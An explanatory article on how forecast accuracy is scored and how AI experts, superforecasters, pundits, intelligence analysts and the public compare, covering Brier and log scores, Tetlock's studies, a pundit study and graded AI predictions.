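# Comparing forecast accuracy across groups: AI experts, professional forecasters, political pundits and the general public

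## How forecast accuracy is scored and which groups are compared

Researchers judge forecasts by how close they came to what later happened, and several have compared the accuracy of whole groups. For AI, these comparisons can help people who have to plan decide which forecasts to use, because the groups disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys forecasters and scores their predictions, found such disagreement in two reports. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when three groups expect an AI system to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median AI expert gave even odds of this by 2030. The median superforecaster, a person selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026)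 gives the groups' median probabilities that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage before the end of 2050: 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

Credentials alone don't settle who counts as an expert. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock found it hard to say what "expert" meant, because highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. He therefore collected predictions that events could prove right or wrong, and waited. AI experts are similarly divided now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched a three-year series of surveys, found that they expect large effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about speed and scale. Experts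 and superforecasters can also disagree with each other. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that the two groups differed strongly on the probability of four extreme societal events.

### The groups

An AI expert, in the widest sense, is someone who works on AI professionally. Such people can claim to know what current systems do well, which methods look promising and what AI laboratories are working on. Studies define the term differently, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) includes economists as well as computer scientists and technologists. The broader term "domain expert" means a specialist in whatever field a question is about, such as AI, biology or climate.

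Superforecasters are identified by their forecasting record and need no special knowledge of the subject. The original ones were the most accurate 2% of participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme of the 2010s. Pundits, who comment on the future in the media, claim something closer to a feel for people and institutions. They seldom state probabilities, so a researcher must either ask them for numbers or convert phrases like "a real possibility" into numbers. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a company called Preseen is trying to score news pundits' track records to decide which of them its AI forecaster should draw on.

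The effective altruism (EA) community is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Many of its members follow AI closely without researching it, which puts them somewhere between experts and informed amateurs. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, wondered whether the average member might forecast AI developments better than the average AI expert. The general public claims no special knowledge, which makes it a useful baseline. If a group can't forecast more accurately than the public on a set of questions, its training or track record has given it little advantage on those questions. These groups also overlap. One person can research AI, belong to the EA community and have a superforecaster's record, so each study needs a rule for classifying such people.

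### Scoring a probability

A forecast can be scored only if its question has a definite answer. In technology, the question is usually about a milestone, meaning a checkable event or test score with a set date, such as an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of a given year. Forecasters call a question resolved once its outcome is known.

The most common measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives the event probability $x$, and $y$ is 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, the score for that question is

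$$(x-y)^2,$$

and the forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this rule in 1950. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The reason it works takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but states $x$. The score she should expect is

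$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=(x-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

She cannot change the term $p(1-p)$. The other term is zero when $x=p$ and positive otherwise, so she does best by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

Under many reasonable-looking scoring rules, forecasters can expect a better score if they report something other than what they believe. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute error, $|x-y|$, as an example. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance expects an error of 0.42 if she reports 30% but only 0.30 if she reports 0%, so a tournament that used this rule would encourage people to exaggerate.

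The log score, the other standard choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.22 for giving the right answer 80% and 4.6 for giving it 1%. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains the score by multiplying together the probabilities a forecaster gave to everything that came true. The log score ranks forecasters by this product, which is the probability a forecaster gave to the whole record if the events are independent. The log score is also strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $x$ has an expected score of $-p\log x-(1-p)\log(1-x)$, which reaches its minimum only at $x=p$. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score.

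The Brier score and the log score treat confident misses differently. If two forecasters give 1% and 0.1% to something that then happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave it 0% would get an infinite log score, and their average would stay infinite however well they forecast afterwards. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares solar flare forecasts from several institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but an infinite log score. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat one wrong "impossible" as an unforgivable sin. But when the question is about a catastrophe, readers mostly want to know whether the chance is closer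 to one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and the Brier score barely reflects that difference.

The choice of scoring rule can decide which group ranks first. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so it is better to choose the rule before seeing the forecasts. Scales also differ in whether a higher or lower score is better. Higher is better on the index that Harford cites from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting that also polls people. On that index, superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI forecasters 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

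### Scoring a range or a date

Many questions about AI ask for a quantity, such as the best score on some benchmark by December. A forecaster then gives a range, or better a full distribution. The usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and it is the Brier score in disguise. Pick any threshold, say 55 points. The forecast implies a probability that the result will be 55 or lower, and the result makes that statement true or false, so it has a Brier score. Do this for every threshold and add up:

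$$\int \big(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le t\}\big)^2\,dt,$$

where $F(t)$ is the forecast probability of a result at or below $t$, and the second term is 1 if the actual result $y$ is at or below $t$ and 0 if not.

Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly between 40 and 60 points and another spreads his between 20 and 80. If the result is 50, she scores 1.7 and he scores 5.0 (lower is again better). If the result is 70, she scores 16.7 and he scores 11.7. A narrow range improves the score when it is right and worsens it when it is wrong. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result. The score is in the question's units, so averaging a score in benchmark points with one in dollars makes no sense.

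Forecasts of dates are harder to score, because a milestone that has not happened yet has no date to compare with. The survey that Levermore scored had asked AI researchers for the years by which each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. He converted the answers into probabilities as of a cut-off 5.5 years after the survey, then applied the Brier score. Where researchers gave a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he rounded their forecast down to 10%. Linear interpolation would give about 24%. If the task had been achieved by the cut-off, the rounded forecast would score 0.81 and the interpolated one 0.57. Levermore acknowledged that the rounding was unfair to the experts. Comparisons between groups on such questions have to convert every group's forecasts in the same way.

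### Calibration and discrimination

A single average hides two different abilities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events that a group puts at 70%, about 70% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The Brier score contains both, in the identity

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{base-rate variance}.$$

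Dimitriadis and colleagues calculate miscalibration, discrimination and base-rate variance from three scores. The first is the group's actual score. For the second, they replace each stated probability with the frequency at which such events happened, keeping the corrected values in the same order as the originals, and score the corrected forecasts. Miscalibration is the improvement from the first score to the second. The third score, the base-rate variance, is that of a forecaster who gives every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened. Discrimination is the improvement from the third score to the second. If a share $r$ of the events happened, the base-rate variance is $r(1-r)$, so it is the same for every group that answers the same questions.

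Now suppose two of ten milestones happen. Group A gave each of the ten a 20% chance. Group B gave 70% to each of the two that happened and 10% to each of the other eight.

| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Group B | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.026 |

Group A was perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the milestones it gave a 20% chance happened, but its forecasts did not distinguish those milestones from the ones that didn't happen. Group B was underconfident, because all of its 70% events happened and none of its 10% events did, and its penalty for this is 0.026. Group B still scores much better than Group A, and it also has the better log score (0.16 against 0.50), so calibration alone is not enough to rank groups.

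Group B may not be miscalibrated. If its probabilities were exactly right, there would be about a one in five chance that both likely milestones happen and all eight unlikely ones fail. Ten questions are far too few to distinguish slight underconfidence from luck.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched observed event rates but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The general match suggests that the platforms were well calibrated, but a platform could achieve the same result by only quoting accurate base rates.

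### The typical member and the group's forecast

"Superforecasters beat experts" can mean that the typical superforecaster beats the typical expert, or that the superforecasters' combined forecast beats the experts' combined forecast. A combined forecast is called an aggregate forecast and is usually the median of the individual forecasts.

Aggregate forecasts have an advantage over individual ones. Suppose three people give 10%, 40% and 70% to a milestone that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.42. Their mean forecast, 40%, scores 0.36. The difference of 0.06 is exactly the variance of the three forecasts, and under the Brier score this holds for any set of forecasts. The median isn't guaranteed to beat the average member, though it is less sensitive to a few extreme forecasts. A study that compares the median of forty superforecasters with individual experts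 therefore gives the superforecasters an advantage. A group whose members disagree a lot can also have a good aggregate score even when its members score poorly on average.

Comparing teams can give a different result from comparing individuals, as a contest between people and AI programs shows. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). In the individual rankings, however, the professionals took the top four places. The team result also depended on which bots were included, as a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

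### Baselines

A Brier score such as Group B's 0.026 means little by itself. Levermore gives some reference points: 0 for complete confidence in everything that turned out right, 0.25 for saying 50% every time, and 0.33 for picking probabilities at random. The last two are easy to beat. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475 with no insight into any of them. So scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, and a group that answers questions about rare disasters will look better than one that answers questions about close elections.

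A baseline is a simple rule for answering the same questions as the groups, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". A fair baseline uses only information available on the day of the forecast. The natural baseline in the ten-milestone example, a constant 20%, is effectively what Group A forecast, but it relies on hindsight because nobody knew beforehand that two of the ten would happen. On a benchmark where AI systems improve every few months, "no change" is easy to beat, so extending the trend line is a much better test of whether experts know something that past results don't already show.

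Some researchers report a skill score, which is the percentage by which a forecaster improves on the baseline's Brier score. Group B's would be 84%. The skill score is easy to understand, but *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, warns that it is not a proper scoring rule, so it is better suited to reporting results than to paying forecasters.

Unanswered questions raise a related problem, since people who skip the hard ones improve their average. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) required every AI model to answer every question. It replaced missing forecasts with 50% on questions from datasets and with the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Karger, Chen and colleagues acknowledged that some would find the second rule too generous, but without it a model could have gained an advantage just by copying the market price.

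## Political experts and pundits

Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about twenty years. His book *Expert Political Judgment*, first published in 2005, compares their accuracy with that of chance, simple rules and people who knew less about the subject. The 284 experts came from politics, universities, business and journalism, and all did some forecasting in their work. They typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

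*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that Tetlock had to promise these professionals anonymity before they would take part. Readers can therefore use his study to compare kinds of expert, but not to judge a particular television pundit.

### Tetlock's questions and results

Most questions offered three possible outcomes. For example, GDP growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Each expert divided ten points among the three, so 5, 3 and 2 points meant probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

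Published counts of the forecasts differ by a factor of about three, probably because some count each forecast once and others count its three probabilities separately. Tetlock and colleagues give about 29,000, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. Senior Correspondent's *A Shift in Trust* (2012) gives 27,450, and three probabilities for each would make 82,350.

Tetlock represented chance as an imaginary dart-throwing chimp that gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third. The chimp's Brier score, averaged over the three outcomes, is 0.22 on every question. The expert who said 50%, 30% and 20% would score 0.13 if the first outcome happened and 0.33 if the third did. An expert who leans the wrong way too often, or too strongly, can therefore do worse than the chimp.

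Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing but slightly worse than a simple extrapolation rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than everyone.

Tetlock also put his questions to Berkeley undergraduates, as a stand-in for unsophisticated forecasters, and they did worse than the experts. Collins calls their performance "truly woeful". Popular accounts tend to leave this result out, but because of it, the study doesn't support the conclusion that anyone's guess is as good as an expert's.

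Well-read non-specialists came much closer to matching the experts. Overall, experts were about as accurate on questions outside their own field as on questions inside it. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that knowledge beyond that of an attentive reader of a good newspaper improves accuracy very little, even when it comes with a doctorate or a professorship.

### Style of reasoning and fame

The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in how they reasoned, not in their political ideology, qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock described two styles of reasoning, using names from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing, apply a single theory to many subjects, and often call an outcome certain or impossible. "Foxes" know many things, combine ideas from different sources, and are comfortable saying "maybe".

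Foxes were slightly more accurate than random guessing and sometimes than the extrapolation rule, while hedgehogs were clearly less accurate than both. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%. Foxes predicted better inside their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs predicted worse inside theirs. Perhaps a hedgehog who knows more about a subject can find more support for a favourite theory.

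Foxes also learned more from surprises. Collins reports that when events went against their forecasts, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount required by probability theory, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But considering too many possibilities could lead foxes into error. In one exercise, Tetlock asked whether Canada would break up, then split the question into detailed scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. The probabilities should still have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and 2.09 among foxes.

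Averaging the forecasts within each group nearly eliminated the accuracy gap between hedgehogs and foxes, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors were in different directions and partly cancelled out. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Choosing foxes therefore matters much more for someone following one pundit than for someone averaging twenty.

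Accounts of the finding on fame differ. Shrink Rap Radio, citing a New Yorker review of the book, reports that better-known and more frequently quoted experts made less reliable predictions. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, a Hamilton College student study by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, summarises the book as finding only that popularity raised experts' confidence but not their accuracy. On either account, fame is no evidence of skill. Producers may prefer guests who sound certain, who are more often hedgehogs, so a link between fame and inaccuracy wouldn't show that television makes people worse at forecasting.

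### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for the "chimp", which stands for random guessing. Tetlock left out questions that any informed person could answer, on which experts would have done well. The fixed options also helped the chimp. Collins points out that it could never predict GDP growth of a million percent, because that wasn't one of the options.

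This is a good objection to the comparison with chance, but it does not explain why the experts did worse than extrapolation. The extrapolation forecasts covered the same questions with the same options, and used no information about politics beyond the recent past. The experts' knowledge should have made their forecasts more accurate than these, but on average it didn't.

Tetlock and his colleagues conceded in 2014 that the study "was not designed to incentivize optimal performance", since it had no public winners or losers. Many experts probably answered without much thought. Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, took part in a tournament where accuracy decided the winner.

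The 284 experts were a varied group, so their poor average could hide some good forecasters. Tetlock agrees that the average is misleading, which is why he separated foxes from hedgehogs, whose accuracy differed. But he found no such difference between newer and more experienced experts, or between people forecasting inside and outside their field. This makes a hidden group of reliable specialists less likely, although a study covering so many subjects could miss a small one.

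Some hedgehogs said they had nearly been right, and others said they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to warn too often than too rarely. Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for both defences, and the gap remained. Others said their theories would prove right in the long run, but the hedgehogs held opposing theories, so at most a few of them could be right. The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in 2011, and Gardner and Tetlock replied that year, in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, that each of his arguments had already been considered in the book or in a 2010 symposium on it.

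### Scoring what pundits say

Pundits have little reason to start giving probabilities. Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, note that everyone expects a famous pundit to beat ordinary people, so a pundit who enters a tournament has little to gain and a good chance of embarrassment. This makes it harder to include pundits in a forecasting test about AI, but researchers could instead collect statements pundits have already made.

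Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. The score of a forecast worded this way depends on how readers interpret it. Suppose a columnist writes that an AI system "could well" win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad next year, and one reader takes this to mean 70% and another 30%. If the system wins, the columnist's Brier score is 0.09 on the first reading and 0.49 on the second. If it doesn't win, the scores are reversed. Because he never gave a number, the columnist can claim foresight after a win or point out after a failure that he only said "could".

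In 2011, Donaldson and colleagues, five students at Hamilton College in New York State, addressed this problem with a dictionary of predictive phrases, each rated from 1 (will not happen) to 5 (will happen), with 3 for a hedge. Two students read each person's statements separately and then agreed on a list of testable predictions. They dropped conditional predictions whose conditions were never met.

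The sample consisted of 26 people. Twenty-five were drawn at random from 56 widely read columnists and frequent guests on the three big Sunday political talk shows in the United States, and the columnist George Will was added because he was so prominent. The group included journalists, senators and a Treasury secretary. Their predictions dated from September 2007 to December 2008, which covered a presidential election.

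Each person gained a point for every prediction that leaned the right way, lost a point for every one that leaned the wrong way and got nothing for a hedge. The students divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten. The economist and columnist Paul Krugman scored highest, at 8.2, with 15 predictions right, one wrong and one hedged. The columnist Cal Thomas scored lowest, at −8.7, with one right and 14 wrong. "Probably" and "certainly" counted the same, so this score, unlike a Brier score, does not account for how confident people were.

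The students concluded that pundits are no more accurate than a coin flip. Six of the 26 did significantly better than a coin, four did significantly worse and the other 16 did not differ significantly from one. But Hamilton College's announcement, *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*, gives nine better, two worse and 14 neither, which adds up to only 25.

The treatment of hedges may explain the difference. The paper's coin-flip test counts a hedged prediction as wrong. George Will had 18 predictions right, 14 wrong and 16 hedged, so he scores significantly worse than a coin flip on this test, even though 56% of his unhedged predictions were right. Without the hedges, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level finds nine people better than a coin flip and two worse, the same numbers as in the announcement.

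Across all 26 people, the paper's score sheets list 229 predictions right, 130 wrong and 77 hedged. (These total 436, although the announcement says 472.) Excluding hedged predictions, they were right 64% of the time. A coin flip is a poor baseline for this figure because people chose their own predictions. Some were very safe, such as Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson's "We will work through this", while many of Senator Lindsey Graham's 27 wrong predictions were different ways of saying that his friend John McCain would win the election.

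Small samples are another weakness. Wheaton (2011) pointed out in *How Accurate Is Your Pundit?* that the columnist Kathleen Parker, with four of six predictions right, ranked above the politician Nancy Pelosi, with 20 of 27. Liberals also scored better than conservatives, in a period when the Democrats won. The students still found this difference after removing predictions about the November election, but were cautious about extending it to other years.

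Neither Tetlock nor the Hamilton students tested pundits on technology milestones. Tetlock asked about political and economic events, and the students' categories included the economy, health care and immigration but not technology. Their results are a reason to doubt a confident pundit's claims about AI, but they don't measure how accurate such claims are.

### Commentators on AI

Records exist for people who comment on AI, though most are informal. Jessica Taylor, who writes on the forum LessWrong, checks old predictions about AI every year. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she assessed 12 predictions, including one of her own. She judged one correct, one partly correct and ten false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, while her own underestimated it.

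The correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025, which Taylor judged mostly false. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense" because she doesn't think counting lines of code is the right measure, though someone who does could have reached a different verdict.

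Only one of the 12 predictions came with a probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar reward) during 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36.

Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Someone who expected an ordinary year probably didn't make a notable prediction. Her tally therefore can't show that AI commentators in general are too optimistic.

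When commentators choose their own predictions, their hit rates can overstate or understate their skill. A cautious commentator can get nine out of ten right by predicting what everybody expects. Getting three out of ten right on events that most people thought had a 5% chance would be much more impressive. Readers can't tell from a hit rate whether a commentator is skilled or chose easy questions unless other people have answered the same ones.

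The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) illustrates another problem, which is that some forecasters grade their own predictions. The report, an annual review of AI, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Since 2018 it has graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count as half and 67% if they count in full. In the latest round, half of the ten predictions were partial hits, so the result depends mostly on how to count them.

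Some of the grades are generous. In 2023 the report predicted that a generative AI company would face an investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election. The graders called this a partial hit and commented, "Not yet, but there's still time." Another prediction was that a large AI company would acquire a maker of specialised AI chips. The report later broadened the wording to "acquires or builds" and recorded a hit. Other grades are strict, such as the partial credit for a prediction that a quantum computing breakthrough would lead to at least five new start-ups, when the graders found about four. One of the newest predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It doesn't define AGI (artificial general intelligence), so the graders will have to choose a definition next year.

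The most detailed self-assessment concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that describes AI advancing to superintelligence by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates from numerical measures that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly above the predicted 18 billion.

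The 65% depends on how they averaged the predictions. They first grouped them into categories, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure, which was less favorable to their scenario. The result for coding time horizons, the length of software task that AI systems can complete reliably, varies even more. Progress was at 104% of the scenario's pace under one version of their forecast and 66% under another, because the graph they first published contained an error.

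They also judged most of their verbal predictions to be on pace, which is harder for an outsider to check. They admit that some were easy and that one was wrong, since the leading AI companies were closer together than in the scenario. Even perfect grading would not produce a Brier score, because the scenario describes a single course of events without probabilities. The scenario also differed slightly from what they thought most likely. In it, AI fully automates coding in 2027, while Taylor gives 2028 as the rough median of their forecasts at the time for an AI that could do this.

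## Superforecasters, intelligence analysts and the public

Tetlock ran the Good Judgment Project with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The project won a forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services. Five university-based teams and a control group took part. The project also led to a widely repeated claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to secret information by about 30%.

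### How the project worked

IARPA asked about 100 to 150 questions a year, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). Most were about geopolitical events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, writes that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%.

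The project recruited thousands of volunteers online. Of these, 83% were men, 74% were US citizens and more than half had postgraduate training, so they weren't a cross-section of the public. Each received $150 for meeting a minimum level of participation, regardless of accuracy, and a leaderboard displayed the 20 best scores.

Each year the project selected the top 2% as superforecasters and grouped them in teams for the following year. Other volunteers forecast alone, in ordinary teams or in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. A randomly chosen group received about an hour of training in probability, common biases and the use of comparison classes (checking how often similar events have happened). The trained forecasters were more accurate in all four years. They also revised their forecasts more often, which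 explains part of the improvement but apparently not all of it.

The project then combined its volunteers' forecasts and "extremized" the result, which means pushing it towards 0 or 1. Suppose ten people each give an event a 70% chance, each for a different reason. Someone who knew all ten reasons would probably be more confident than any of them. One common formula replaces the combined forecast $p$ with

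$$\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a},$$

where $a$ is greater than 1. With $a=2$, 70% becomes 84%. The Brier score then improves from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens and worsens from 0.49 to 0.71 if it doesn't. The adjustment therefore helps only if events with a combined forecast of 70% really happen more than about 77% of the time.

### The project's results

Kokotajlo reports that the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. These percentages appear to be reductions in the Brier score. Within the project, teams of ordinary forecasters beat the crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15% to 30%. Combined, these margins would put the superforecaster teams' Brier score 39% to 50% below the crowd's.

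The tournament used Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so a yes-or-no forecast scores twice what it would under the version given earlier. In the second year, a forecaster who gave every answer equal odds would have scored 0.53. The best superforecaster, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14.

Luck can't explain most of the superforecasters' advantage. About 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, but almost all would have lost it if they had just been lucky. Working in elite teams probably helped them stay at the top, though. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, credit teamwork as well as training and the selection of the best performers.

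The best forecasters also scored higher than the others on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, so the project doesn't show that subject knowledge is useless. It also doesn't directly show how well anyone can predict advanced AI because, as Kokotajlo points out, its questions were mainly about geopolitics and about events a few years away at most.

### Where the 30% claim came from

In a Washington Post column on 1 November 2013, David Ignatius wrote, citing a participant in the project, that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages and other secret data.

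Later writers supported the figure with an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues. But its 139 questions ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, note that fewer than 20% had closed when the column appeared. Ignatius may have seen results from the previous year, but they don't know. Much of the data on the analysts' performance is still classified, so outsiders can't check.

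Goldstein's paper compared forecasts from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, in which analysts with access to classified information traded on the tournament's questions, with those from All Surveys Logit, the project's most accurate method of combining forecasts. All Surveys Logit used recent forecasts from volunteers who had stated probabilities directly. It gave more weight to volunteers with better records, more expertise and more promising psychological profiles, then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23, while All Surveys Logit scored 0.15, which is 34.7% better before rounding.

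All Surveys Logit combined forecasts from superforecasters and a much larger number of regular forecasters, but a 2017 paper by Mellers, Tetlock and others described the result as superforecasters beating analysts by roughly 30%. Tetlock was more careful in a statement quoted by Kokotajlo, saying that the *project* had beaten a prediction market inside the intelligence community by "25 or 30 percent".

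### People and methods

Goldstein's comparison changes both the people and the method. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb Research, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022) separated the two as far as the data allowed.

| Forecasters | Method of combining forecasts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Project volunteers | All Surveys Logit | 0.15 |
| Intelligence analysts | Prediction market | 0.23 |
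| Project volunteers | Prediction market | About the same as the analysts' market |
| Project volunteers | Simple average | Notably worse than the analysts' market |
| Intelligence analysts | All Surveys Logit | No data |

The project's forecasters and the analysts were about equally accurate when both used a prediction market. When the project used a simple average of its forecasts, it was less accurate than the analysts. It led by 34.7% only when it used its best algorithm, which nobody applied to the analysts' forecasts.

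The analysts' market was at a disadvantage because it had few trades. A market price changes only when somebody trades, so in a quiet market it can stay out of date for days after important news. This problem is hard to avoid in a market for classified work, which has to exclude almost everyone. A poll can use each person's latest forecast without waiting for a trade, and an algorithm can then give more weight to the best forecasters.

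Leech and Yagudin think a better algorithm would have closed part of the gap, but they can't say how much. A commenter on their review, Tim Oliver, suggested other possible causes, including the $150 payments and a tendency to trust secret information too much. The project also picked All Surveys Logit after seeing the results, but this probably made little difference, because several of its other methods came within 2%.

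The scoring may have helped the project too. It averaged each question's daily Brier scores over the days the question was open. If a question asks whether something will happen within ten days, the first day's forecast makes up half of the score if the event happens on day two, but only a tenth if it never happens. Forecasters can therefore expect a better score if they exaggerate the chance of an early "yes". The project rewarded its poll forecasters on this score, while traders in both markets had no such incentive.

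It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting within their areas of expertise. They chose which questions to answer, and Christian Ruhl, another commenter, pointed out that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

Analysts normally forecast by writing reports, not by trading in a market. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked five other analysts to read such reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was significantly more accurate than the reports. Mandel (2019) disagreed in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. As with pundits, the score for a verbal forecast depends heavily on who interprets it. The reports' average Brier score ranged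 from 0.145 to 0.362 across the five readers, and readers who were better forecasters themselves inferred more accurate probabilities from them.

### The wider evidence on experts

Leech and Yagudin also looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with other groups. They were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that skilled forecasters beat simple models. They called the conclusion about the public almost trivial, because people who take up forecasting are more interested in current affairs and usually try harder.

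One review found little evidence that top forecasters beat domain experts. Some of the studies it covered used experts who weren't aiming only for accuracy, and others had too few experts for a reliable combined forecast. The best study found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. An unpublished extension of that study was the only work to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters led by about 3%.

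Leech also checked his and others' recollection that Tetlock's earlier book had shown top generalists matching experts. He found that the "dilettantes" in the book's main comparison had doctorates and were forecasting outside their own area. Their good results are therefore weak evidence about generalists without doctoral training.

For AI forecasts, the two reviewers suggested recruiting competent machine learning researchers who enjoy forecasting, since expertise might matter more in a technical field. They were only 40% confident in this idea. The review took about two weeks of one person's time, and the reviewers described most of their conclusions as uncertain.

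Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters. The objection is fair, because a study of other skilled forecasters can't show that superforecasters fail to beat experts. But it also means there is little support for the claim that superforecasters beat experts.

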